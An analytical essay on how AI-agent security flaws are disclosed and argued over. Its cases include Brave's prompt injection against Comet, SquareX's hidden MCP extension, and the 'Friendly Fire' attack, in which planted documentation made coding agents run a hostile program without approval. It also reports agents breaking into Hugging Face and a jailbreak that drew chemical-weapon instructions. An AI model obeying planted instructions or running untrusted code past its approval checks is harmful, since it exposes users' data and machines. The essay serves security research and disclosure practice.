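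Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wrote that their motive was to raise standards for everyone, and that the research would help Brave, Perplexity and other browsers. Their post also advertises Brave. It begins by describing what Leo will do and ends by promising secure AI browsing to Brave's nearly 100 million users. Brave also gained a reputation from the work. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Kaul Sahib's website, says that the research shaped the public conversation in 2025, and lists coverage by NBC News, TechCrunch and other outlets. A company can want safer browsers and also want people to choose its browser, so the advertising doesn't show that the stated motive was false.

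In *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) accepted Brave's finding but cited the proverb that people in glass houses shouldn't throw stones, because Brave was building the same kind of product. He also doubted Brave's proposal to separate the user's instructions from the contents of a web page, since a language model processes both as one stream.

Later research supports Brave's wider point about Comet. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text planted on one website could make an agent reveal private data it had seen on another. The tests used imitation websites and invented data, and a run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Comet running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 92 of 150 runs (61 percent), and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, leaked in 99 of 150 (66 percent).

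This resembled Brave's attack, except that the agent had already handled the private data during an earlier task, whereas Brave's planted text made Comet fetch it. Wang and colleagues are academics at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley with no competing browser to sell, but they did have their own defense to promote. They reported that it stopped every leak on a test they had also written. Outsiders can check this more easily than most vendors' claims because the team released its code and data.

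### SquareX and Comet

In November 2025, SquareX reported that the Comet browser came with two extensions that users could neither see in the normal list nor turn off. One could start MCP servers on the user's computer, and so run any command there. Browsers normally prevent websites and extensions from doing this.

SquareX contacted Perplexity on November 4 and published its finding on November 19. Its press release, *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (2025), referred to "Full Device Control via AI Browsers" in the headline. *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, also from SquareX, placed the finding beside an invitation to "Secure Your AI Browser with SquareX Today".

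In *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity told SecurityWeek that SquareX's research was "fake security research". It pointed out that in SquareX's video, a person turns on developer mode and installs a malicious extension by hand. It also said that users consent when they install a local MCP tool and confirm each later command. SquareX answered that its researchers had installed no such tool and had never seen a request for permission. Both could be right if Perplexity's consent screens appeared for commands sent the usual way but not for commands sent directly by the hidden extension.

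The companies also disagree about what happened when SquareX reported the flaw. SquareX says it received no response. Perplexity told TechRadar, for *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, that SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document, which Perplexity couldn't open, and had ignored its request for access. Neither company has included the correspondence in its account, so readers can't tell who is right. Some finders publish quickly when a vendor doesn't respond (modzero does so after 14 days), but they first need to make sure the vendor can read the report. SquareX could have pasted a summary into the message, or asked CERT/CC to try contacting Perplexity.

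Perplexity changed Comet anyway. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that an update disabled the disputed feature shortly after publication, without public notice. A spokesperson confirmed this and attributed it to an "abundance of caution", because the publicity would encourage people to try their own attacks. The update shows that the feature existed and that Perplexity could do without it, at least for a while, but not that SquareX's attack was realistic, because a company may remove a feature just to end a dispute.

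It is better to judge the attack by what it gives someone who has already met its conditions. An attacker who can persuade a person to enable developer mode and install a malicious extension can perhaps persuade them to run malware directly, so the attack in SquareX's video adds little. An attacker who can secretly alter Comet's official updates also gains little, since any company that installs software on people's computers could harm them that way. Perplexity similarly said that every technology company faces the risk of criminals tricking an employee who has access to its products.

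But SquareX also described a third route, through a flaw in one of Perplexity's websites. Such a flaw normally puts a user's data on that site at risk, but in Comet it could have let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. SquareX didn't demonstrate this route, and Perplexity's complaint about the video doesn't address it.

An outside expert also criticized the browser design behind the part of the attack that the video did show. Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* quotes the expert, Litty, as saying that browsers like Comet commonly use built-in extensions to provide features, which is not a problem in itself. But Litty thought users should not be able to replace such trusted components through the browser's extension settings, even in developer mode. SquareX had therefore found a risky design worth reporting, but it claimed more in its headline than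 its demonstration proved.

### Tests a reader can apply

A reader usually can't repeat the finder's experiment, but can ask these questions about the published account:

| | Replit on Lovable | Brave on Comet (August) | SquareX on Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the finder declare its interest? | Yes in its emails, which appear only at the end of the public statement | Yes, in the first paragraph | It advertises its product beside the finding |
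| Has anyone else reproduced the flaw? | A Palantir engineer found it independently | Perplexity acknowledged it, and academics later found similar leaks | SquareX says three outside researchers did |
| What does an attacker need first? | An internet connection | A user who asks for a summary of a hostile page | Control of a Perplexity site, the network connection or an extension |
| Did the finder test its own product the same way? | No such test reported | No such test reported | No such test reported |
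| How much notice did the vendor get? | 69 days from the first email | 26 days, with an apparent fix | 15 days, with a report the vendor says it couldn't open |
| Does the text support the headline? | Mostly | Yes | Only under conditions the headline leaves out |

Reproduction by an outsider is the most useful of these because it settles whether the flaw exists, regardless of what the finder stands to gain. It works best when the outsider is named or publishes their method. The work of SquareX's three researchers would be stronger evidence if readers could find out what they did.

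Once someone has confirmed a flaw, its preconditions show how much it matters. They may appear far below the headline, and large numbers near the top can also mislead. Palmer's advisory lists all versions of Lovable as vulnerable, but the scan found inadequate rules in one app in ten. The critical score of 9.3 describes what an attacker could do to an affected app, not how many apps were affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that the attack could be automated but rated its technical impact as partial, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

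Of the three, Brave has since done the most to let people judge its own product. In April 2025, months before Brave wrote about Comet, stellersjay reported a prompt injection in Leo through HackerOne (*Prompt Injection via GitHub Patch in Brave AI Chat (Leo)*). The August post didn't mention this, and mentioning it would have been fairer to Perplexity. When Brave later released its own browsing agent for testing, it called the technology "inherently dangerous" and said that its safeguards did not eliminate prompt injection. It kept the agent in a separate profile, away from the user's logged-in accounts, and offered double the usual bounty for flaws. These steps are a good answer to Willison's proverb, but they don't measure how secure the agent is. Wang and colleagues didn't include Brave, so their results don't show whether it leaks less than Comet.

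Replit does worse on this question. Its customers also build apps by describing them to an AI, and Replit's *Shared responsibility model* tells them, "You own the code Agent generates and you’re responsible for it." Replit expects customers to deal with any flaws they find in apps they built, which is close to Lovable's reason for disputing the CVE. But in 2025, Masad had said that nobody could expect novice developers to check low-level security settings.

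Masad answered a similar complaint in May 2026. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Replit, Lovable and two other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several of the leaks in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Masad replied that people being able to open public apps was "expected behavior".

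The two cases differ because a Replit customer can make an app private with one click, while a Lovable customer in 2025 had to understand database rules. But Red Access said that some of the tools made apps public by default, so some owners may never have decided to publish anything. Masad had argued in 2025 that a tool should make it hard to expose data by accident, and it is fair to hold Replit to the same standard.

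Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) reported that Masad also objected that Red Access had contacted Replit less than 24 hours before going to the press. Lovable and Base44, another of the companies, complained that Red Access's reports left out the web addresses they needed to investigate. These are good objections to how Red Access gave notice, though some of the exposed apps disappeared from public view after it told the companies. Masad promised on X that Replit would make the affected apps private and tell their owners if Red Access supplied a list. Palmer gave Lovable far more time and detail, but his first message was a public post that named a leaking site.

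### Whether motive matters when the flaw is real

When a flaw exposes people's home addresses, they gain nothing by questioning the finder's motives. A competitor's engineers may also be the best people to look for flaws. Brave's team knew where an AI browser was likely to fail because they were building one, and their employer had a reason to pay for the work. Testers with no commercial stake may never examine the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rated Comet among the most autonomous of the agents it covered but found "no documented third-party testing" of it. Readers who ignored everyone with something to sell would have learned much less about Comet's flaws.

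Attacking a finder's motive is also an easy way for a vendor to avoid discussing the flaw, as Osika's reply to Masad shows. Vendors have interests too. Perplexity was defending its own browser when it called SquareX's work fake, and it had wrongly believed that the flaw Brave reported was fixed. According to PPC Land, Perplexity had also dismissed reports from LayerX, another security firm, as having no security impact, although LayerX said a single malicious link could extract a user's email and calendar data.

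The opposing argument is that each report can be accurate while the overall picture is misleading. Suppose a company tests its own browser and four competing ones, and each has a 60 percent chance of failing. If the company publishes only its competitors' failures, readers will learn of 2.4 failures on average (4 × 0.6) and none in the company's own product. They would see the same reports whether its own browser had passed or failed, so customers choosing between browsers can't use the reports to judge whether the company's is safer.

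A finder with a commercial interest also has a reason to recommend its own product. SquareX's page moves directly from Comet's flaw to SquareX's software. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) promotes "a better vibe coding alternative", although another company's staff had found the flaw. A recommendation can still be sound, as Brave's advice to keep agents away from logged-in accounts was. But it needs its own evidence, because a leak in Lovable's apps doesn't show that a competitor's apps are secure.

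The finder's motive matters most during testing. The scan gave Replit's staff a list of a competitor's customers whose apps leaked data. Such a list is useful to a sales team, although nobody has shown that the staff misused it. A competitor that collects more data than it needs will also have trouble showing that safety was its main purpose, which the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research requires.

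Readers should therefore believe a finder with a commercial interest about a flaw that others have reproduced, but be more skeptical of the finder's severity claims, comparisons and remedies. Later security problems in Lovable's apps are one reason not to dismiss a report because of its source. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reported that in February 2026, two months before Lovable's own leak became public, an entrepreneur named Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in a single app featured by Lovable.

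A finder with a competing product can make its report easier to trust by testing on accounts it owns, running the same test on its own product and publishing both results. It can ask CERT/CC to confirm the flaw and set the publication date, so that a rival doesn't control the timing. It can also let the vendor check the draft, as Brave did in June 2026 before publishing flaws in Mozilla's Tabstack and a writing assistant called Cotypist. According to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, Brave sent each vendor the passages about its product, and both confirmed that they were accurate. Mozilla, which makes a competing browser, thanked Brave for "clean, professional coordination". If SquareX had sent Perplexity a draft, the two companies could have found out before publication that Perplexity couldn't open the report, and could have settled whether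 Comet asked for permission.

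## Moving from a flaw to criticism of the company

Finders with nothing to sell can also claim more than their evidence supports. An article about a flaw in an AI agent often makes four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the flaw exists, the vendor handled it badly, the company puts growth before security, and nobody should sell this kind of product for this use.

### What each claim needs

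| Claim | Evidence it needs | What one flaw contributes |
|---|---|---|
| This flaw exists | A test on a named version, with the settings and the number of attempts and successes | Everything, if the test is sound |
| The vendor handled it badly | Dated correspondence, the vendor's promises and its explanation | Nothing until the vendor responds or fails to |
| The company puts growth before security | Decisions in which managers knew of a risk and accepted it for commercial reasons, or a worse record than similar companies | Very little |
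| This kind of product should not be sold for this use | The same weakness in several products, safeguards that fail in that use, and a comparison with the alternatives | An example of what can go wrong |

A single flaw is strong evidence against a vendor's promise. If a vendor advertises that its agent never sends files without approval, one file sent without approval proves that claim false. But it doesn't show how often this happens or why the company allowed it.

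An accusation that a company handled a report badly depends on records that readers can check. Willison noted that each of Johann Rehberger's posts describes how he reported the flaw. The exact words of a vendor's reply can matter too. *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece in The Register, quotes Anthropic as telling OX Security that its MCP design "does not represent a secure default". The flyingpenguin article on the same dispute quotes the sentence without the "not", which fits better with Anthropic's refusal to change the design. The "not" turns a defense of the design into an admission, and a finder can prevent this kind of discrepancy by publishing the original email.

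It is much harder to show that a company puts growth before security, because careful companies also mishandle some reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful vendor mishandles 10 percent of reports and a careless one 40 percent, and that a reader thinks a vendor is equally likely to be either. If the reader checks one report at random and the vendor mishandled it, the chance that the vendor is careless rises to 80 percent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1)).

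But people write articles about the reports that went wrong. A careful vendor that mishandles one report in ten has an 88 percent chance of mishandling at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), and a careless vendor almost certainly mishandles at least one. Learning only that a vendor mishandled at least one of 20 reports therefore raises the chance that it is careless from 50 percent to about 53 percent (1 / (1 + 0.88) ≈ 0.53). The share of reports that a vendor mishandles would be far better evidence, but outsiders rarely know it.

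An incident is more informative when it involves a decision that outsiders can examine. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Heidy Khlaaf blamed the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the break-in. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which posted the interview in which she said this. Investigators can check whether OpenAI skipped those practices, but they would also need evidence of its reasons to show that it did so for the sake of growth.

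Claims about a whole class of products need a survey of those products. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reported verified flaws in 118 MCP servers. That is better evidence about MCP software than any single flaw, although the failure rate depends on how many servers the researchers checked and how they chose them. Even a high rate wouldn't show that people should stop using such software, since programmers may be able to fix most of the flaws.

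Governments may act on much less evidence than a survey. When the US restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company believed a single reported jailbreak had prompted the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who had seen the findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work and not mass exploitation.

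### What "Friendly Fire" tested

On July 8, 2026, Khlaaf and her colleague Boyan Milanov published "Friendly Fire", an attack on coding agents. Their employer, the AI Now Institute, studies AI policy and doesn't sell a competing agent. The attack exploits agents that are checking other people's code for security problems, a use that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise.

In the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Milanov and Khlaaf tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added their own program and text that would mislead an agent. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents ran the planted program without asking for approval, which would have let a real attacker run commands on the user's machine.

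Both agents were in modes that use an AI classifier to approve commands it considers safe, and ask the user only about the rest. Milanov and Khlaaf call this setup an "out-of-the-box configuration" because they added no plugins or special settings files. But The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that users have to turn these modes on. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* calls the modes the default, which makes the danger sound more widespread than it is.

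The researchers developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Opus 4.8 recognized that the planted program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 didn't find the prompt injections in geopy when the researchers asked them directly whether it contained any.

Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", but give no counts. That could mean 20 successes in 20 runs or 20 in 200. Either would prove that the flaw exists, but someone deciding whether to use these agents needs to know how often the attacks succeed.

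The researchers told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside both disclosure policies, and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment before the site published its article. A long embargo would have done little good, because the researchers were not asking for a particular bug fix and users could protect themselves immediately by turning the modes off. But the researchers don't say when they told the companies or whether either replied. A sentence with that information would have let readers judge whether the companies had a fair chance to respond.

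In the public code, the researchers replaced the hostile program with a harmless one, and they offered the original only to AI companies and other researchers who asked for it. The Hacker News knew of no real attacks using the method.

### Whether agents are unfit for safety-critical use

The AI Now Institute concluded from this work that AI agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains". A system is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people, as it could at a power plant. A US executive order in June had promoted the use of AI for cyber defense, so the institute had reason to address governments. But its conclusion depends on two further claims: that better models won't solve the problem, and that safeguards around the model won't either.

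The evidence that a model update can't fix the flaw is fairly good. One attack worked on four models from two companies, so the flaw wasn't specific to one product. The claim also fits the general explanation of prompt injection, that a language model has no separate channel for trusted instructions. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed with the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The claim depends mainly on the general explanation, since a future model may differ from the four tested.

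The claim about safeguards is much weaker. In its policy summary, the institute states that the mitigations engineers commonly use "will fail to protect against this attack". In the technical brief, Milanov and Khlaaf write more cautiously that a sandbox "may not be sufficient", and cite two earlier flaws that let programs escape from Claude Code's sandbox. They did not try to escape from one. They also doubt that human approval would help, citing research on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, but did not test this either.

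Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings would contain most of the attack. With these settings, Codex asks the user before running a command, cuts off network access and stops programs from changing files outside the project. Vaughan infers this containment from the settings, reports no test, and concedes that a tired user might approve the planted program. Someone could test much of this by repeating the attack with the defaults on and recording what the program reached.

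Mahammadli objected to the institute's broad conclusion for a different reason. He blamed a setup in which one agent reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. An agent that can only read code and report to a person could not have run the planted program.

The institute also advises against using an agent's output for safety-critical decisions when the agent has read untrusted material. The two models' failure to find the planted text gives this advice some support, because an agent that misses hostile instructions may also report that hostile code is safe. But human reviewers and conventional scanners miss things too, so showing that agents are unfit for this work would require comparing them with the reviewers they would replace or assist.

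The institute's position is easier to defend if the seller has to prove that a product is safe, as people usually expect for aircraft or medical devices. A working attack and the lack of a proven defense are then enough reason to withhold approval. But they support only the claim that nobody has shown agents to be fit for this use, which is weaker than the claim that agents are unfit. Milanov and Khlaaf come close to the weaker claim at the end of their recommendations, where they urge governments to reconsider rapid deployment until someone has dealt with these risks.

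For the tested setup, the evidence is already strong enough to firmly recommend that nobody let an agent approve its own commands while it reviews a stranger's code on a machine that holds important keys.

### Alt Security and the Anthropic headline

Newsweek's report on Alt Security shows how one company can be blamed for flaws in another's products. Matthews published it on November 25, 2026, six days after Anthropic's stock market debut, under a headline about flaws in "Anthropic tech". The most serious flaw the article describes was in a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and it let the researchers bypass some authentication checks and perform unauthorized operations in a test account. Another was in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform, and three more were in a tool that helps AI assistants work with code.

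Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, gave Matthews a more careful account than the headline. She said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol itself, and that she didn't blame any one company or AI lab. She also praised Anthropic's December 2025 donation of MCP to a foundation.

The attribution became less accurate the next day, when the headline of an article for Taiwanese readers, *Anthropic開源協定爆資安漏洞 企業內網與原始碼恐遭入侵* (何, 2026), placed the flaws in "Anthropic's open-source protocol". The text correctly placed them in software built on the protocol but left out Hen's explanation. 何 also wrote that dozens of flaws were unfixed, whereas Matthews had written that many of the dozens Alt Security had reported privately were still unfixed.

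Someone who runs the AWS server needs to update it, but may not realize this from a headline about Anthropic. A headline such as "Researchers find dozens of flaws in software that connects AI to other systems" would have been less striking but more useful. A finder can't control the headline, but can offer the reporter a one-sentence summary that names the affected products.

A headline should normally name whoever can fix the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) rightly named Anthropic, which had made the server. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) concerned official code that many products share. MCP belonged to the foundation by then, so it made sense for the headline to name the SDK rather than Anthropic.

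Alt Security's findings could still support a criticism of MCP if the protocol had encouraged developers to repeat the same mistake, as OX Security argued that another part of MCP did. To make that case, Alt Security would need to show that the flaws had a common cause and that changing MCP would have prevented them.

Hen told Matthews that "we as an industry are choosing adoption right now" over security. The number of unfixed flaws is only weak evidence for this broad claim. Hen herself offered another explanation for the flaws, that businesses receive so many warnings that they can't fix everything.

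The timing also raises questions about motive. Alt Security shared its findings with Newsweek within days of the debut, which had valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. AWS had already published a bulletin about its flaw on October 27. The debut probably made the story more attractive to readers, but that doesn't show anyone wanted to hurt Anthropic's share price. Publishing just before the debut would have looked more suspicious. A finder can avoid this suspicion by setting the publication date when reporting the flaw and by disclosing any financial interest in the company's share price.

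### Separating the advisory from the argument

A technical advisory should contain what an administrator needs: the affected versions, what an attacker can do, the conditions for an attack, the fix or workaround, and the dates. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), published in July about an earlier flaw in the same server, is a good example. It explains that the server could keep running without enforcing the customer's restrictions on an agent, and doesn't discuss whether companies are adopting AI too quickly. People can cite such an advisory without endorsing anyone's criticism, and it remains useful even if the criticism turns out to be wrong.

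The AI Now Institute published its technical account and policy brief as separate documents, but the separation was incomplete. In the technical account's introduction, Milanov and Khlaaf accuse AI companies of making "dubious claims" about what AI can do for attackers. The institute also put its most confident statements about safeguards in the policy summary, whose intended readers are the least likely to check them against the experiment. OX Security also separated its material. It listed the affected products in *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and advertised its own product in *New Webinar*, a page about "Anthropic's MCP Failure".

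Before publishing criticism, the finder should offer the company a right of reply. Reporting the flaw is not enough, because a vendor may know for months that its agent leaks files without knowing that the finder plans to accuse it of putting growth first. The finder should send the company the accusation and the evidence several days before publication, with a question it can answer, such as whether anyone tested the product for its advertised use. The finder should then include the reply in the article or state that none came. The company cannot veto publication. If the article blames several companies, each should have the same chance to respond.

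The wording should also let readers separate the test result from the finder's opinion. Consider this invented sentence about an imaginary company:

> Our attack proves that Acme cares more about growth than safety and that AI agents have no place in hospitals.

A version that fits the evidence might read:

> In 9 of 20 trials on March 3, text planted in an email made Acme's assistant (version 4.1, default settings) send a test file to an outside address. Acme acknowledged our report on March 5 but had not released a fix by June 3. We think hospitals should keep the assistant away from patient records until it requires a person's approval to send files to outside addresses.

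Readers can now accept the test result even if they disagree about hospitals, and Acme can dispute the dates without disputing the flaw. The statement about growth is gone because none of this evidence concerns Acme's motives. The finder could restore it with evidence such as a memo in which managers postponed the repair to meet a sales target.

### Whether separation helps companies avoid the argument

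Critics can object that this separation suits the companies. A vendor can patch the example in the advisory, announce that it has fixed the flaw and ignore the argument about design. Friendly Fire provides some evidence for this. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks that hid instructions in an agent's configuration files. Milanov and Khlaaf put their instructions in ordinary documentation, which those patches didn't cover.

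The way companies handle reports also favors flaws they can patch. AppSec Santa (2026) compared Friendly Fire with GhostApproval, a set of flaws in how coding agents handle files, which the security firm Wiz published around the same time. Several vendors had fixed the GhostApproval flaws, and some had assigned CVEs. Friendly Fire had no patch and fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. A finder who published only advisories would therefore have trouble raising a design weakness.

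Finders can meet this objection by publishing both documents on the same day and linking them to each other. They should state in the advisory which weakness will remain after the patch, and request a specific design change in the commentary. After Friendly Fire, for example, a critic could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to turn off automatic approval whenever an agent reviews code from outside the user's organization. Either company could answer that the change would make the agent too slow, and customers could then decide whether they agree. If a company patches the example without answering, the finder can try a new version of the attack and add the result to the advisory.

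A company can also evade criticism when everything is in one article, by responding to the weakest claim and ignoring the rest. Vaughan and Mahammadli, who don't speak for the vendors, both accepted that the models have a lasting weakness but disputed the broader conclusions drawn from it. Anthropic or OpenAI could have used the same objections to avoid discussing whether to advertise these modes for checking strangers' code.

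## What publication does to later cooperation

In many of the disputes over AI agents, cooperation had failed before anyone published, although vendors often warn that hostile publication makes it harder for finders and companies to work together. Cursor had stopped answering Mindgard, for example, and Cline had not given its finder a substantive reply.

These timelines come mostly from the finders, and someone whose report went smoothly has little reason to write a hostile article. They are good evidence that neglecting a report can lead to publication, but not of how publication affects the next report. In one of the few cases with a follow-up, Brave privately reported another flaw to Perplexity six weeks after publishing its first article about Comet. The quarrel evidently didn't stop Brave from reporting, but it may still have made Perplexity more guarded. A proper test would compare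 how quickly vendors answer the same finders before and after a critical article, and none of the studies discussed below does that.

### Why parties who will deal again keep their word

When a finder agrees to an embargo and a vendor agrees to repair a flaw, neither can usually force the other to comply. Each can threaten not to cooperate in the future, but that threat matters only if they are likely to deal with each other again.

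The theory of repeated games, a branch of economics, makes this precise. Suppose that each case that goes well is worth b to one of the parties, that breaking a promise brings it an extra gain of g, and that after every case there is a probability p that the two will deal with each other again. The expected number of later cases is then p/(1 − p). If the other side notices a broken promise with probability q, and ends the relationship when it does, keeping the promise pays when

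g < q × b × p/(1 − p)

Suppose b is $1,000 and g is $2,000. A professional finder with a 90 percent chance of another case after each one can expect nine more, so breaking an embargo when the vendor will know who did it puts $9,000 at risk. Someone who found one flaw by accident and has a 20 percent chance of dealing with the vendor again risks only $250. The professional should keep the promise, while the other finder gains by breaking it, though conscience or concern for users may prevent that.

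Opaque triage lowers q because a finder who hears nothing for three months can't tell whether the vendor is working on a difficult repair or has forgotten the report. If finders notice only one broken promise in five, a vendor that expects nine more cases risks $1,800 by breaking one, which is less than it gains. Many vendors also promise nothing that a finder could check. Piao and colleagues found service commitments, such as a response time, in 65 percent of the policies that mention AI and 31 percent of those that don't. Only about a quarter of all 264 companies, including those with no policy, make such a commitment.

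Staff turnover has a similar effect. A new triager may not know what a predecessor promised, and a finder who trusted one engineer has no particular reason to trust the replacement.

Google and Microsoft had good reason to expect further dealings when they quarreled in January 2015. Google had published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft (2015) acknowledged that Google had kept to its announced timeline, but complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Google then added a 14-day grace period, which would have covered this case. Because Microsoft had known about the deadline from the start, Google had broken no promise, and the companies could settle the dispute by changing the published rule.

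A company that expects to work with a researcher again may stay polite without agreeing with the researcher's findings. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests many companies' models before release and has personal contacts at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

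### How coordinators and public records help

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can give a one-off finder some of the advantages of a regular one. The finder may never contact the vendor again, but CERT/CC will, so a vendor that misleads CERT/CC risks being doubted in the next case. The coordinator can also assure the vendor that an unknown finder's report is worth reading. This may partly explain Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors responded faster when CERT/CC had handled a flaw.

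Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a shared scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish under their own names. The participating companies would pay for the bounties, so the body would need some protection against losing its funding when a company thought a grade was too harsh.

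The body would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long repairs took. Such records raise q, because people outside a dispute can see who keeps their word. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that, until such a body exists, an independent expert should hear appeals against a company's severity grades. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the published totals would include those decisions. That seems a practical remedy for severity disputes, since a company would find it hard to justify overruling the expert thirty times in a year, even if doing so once may be reasonable.

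Finders need track records too. Project Zero publishes its deadlines and exceptions, so a vendor dealing with the team for the first time can look up how it has treated other vendors.

### What finders report about disclosure

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence about finders' experience. In 2019 the researchers asked 56 bug bounty participants to list what attracted them and what caused them trouble. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, had 159 people rate the importance of each, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

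Communication problems came out as the most serious difficulty, especially unresponsive companies and disputes over how to grade a flaw. People were also dissatisfied with the platforms' triage and mediation. Legal safe harbors mattered to them in several contexts.

The method affects what these results mean. The researchers didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". They used only which of two factors a person had rated higher, and estimated a worth, π, for each factor, such that the probability of someone preferring factor j to factor k is

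πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ)

A factor with three times the worth of another should rank above it in three out of four comparisons. The result ranks the problems by importance but doesn't measure how often they happen, so it doesn't show that most reports go unanswered.

The study also complicates the argument from repeated dealing, because earning a reputation was among the least important reasons people gave for taking part. If finders care little about their reputation, the threat of losing it won't do much to stop them from breaking an embargo. But payment was among the most important reasons, and a finder who doesn't care about reputation may still want the same company to pay for the next report.

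Akgul and colleagues asked why participants leave bounty programs and, separately, what difficulties they face, then merged the two lists because the answers overlapped so much. Slow replies and disputes are therefore plausible reasons for quitting. But we can't tell from the study how many people quit, because most of those who rated the factors probably came from a group with recent public reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which was unlikely to include anyone who had already given up.

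Piao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues as finding that academic security researchers have also met inconsistent procedures and even hostility. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) reviews earlier work in which people who reported flaws struggled to reach anyone responsible and sometimes met negative reactions.

In research that Neef and colleagues summarize, companies said they had distrusted finders before starting a disclosure program, and afterwards struggled with poor reports and with working out which employee was responsible for a product. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on interviews with representatives of 24 web-hosting providers, found that the providers often did little about reports because they considered the problem outside the service they sold. A finder who receives no answer may assume bad faith when the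 company has decided that the flaw is the customer's responsibility. Cursor and Lovable both divided responsibility in much the same way, but if a company explains this at the start, the finder can at least dispute it.

### People who test AI systems

There is little evidence so far about people who report flaws in AI, and most of it consists of individual accounts. Piao and colleagues studied what companies promise in their policies, and they list a study of finders' experiences with AI reports as future work.

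Barton-Cooper describes one of the most troubling cases. In October 2025, he found a jailbreak that got a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI, to comply with many kinds of harmful request. He reported it to the email address that the company's bounty rules gave for such reports, and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. An earlier case suggests the problem isn't limited to jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and Anderson, who published their experience in 2022, told several companies about a flaw in commercial language-processing systems and received little response. Most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

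Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, write that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work, and that some researchers have been told to redact findings. They see a parallel with early computer security, where similar obstacles eventually led to today's disclosure procedures. That history is encouraging, but it includes years when frustrated researchers posted full details of flaws to the Bugtraq mailing list.

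Something similar may already be happening with jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find them publish on X because the alternative is a nondisclosure agreement with no end date. They give no count, and some people may publish there because they want an audience.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

A 2026 dispute over Windows shows how publication and retaliation can provoke each other. On April 2, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a working exploit for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. More exploits followed, all for zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch when they become public. Two came out within hours of Microsoft's May security updates. Rapid7 (2026) pointed out that this timing gave them maximum visibility and left Microsoft unable to respond without an unscheduled patch.

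Microsoft replied on May 27 in *A shared responsibility* (2026). It named six flaws that the finder had published without warning the company, and called the release of exploit code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". It also said that its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings legal cases against criminals, would keep pursuing attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". The post didn't name the finder, but many security researchers read it as a threat against people who publish flaws.

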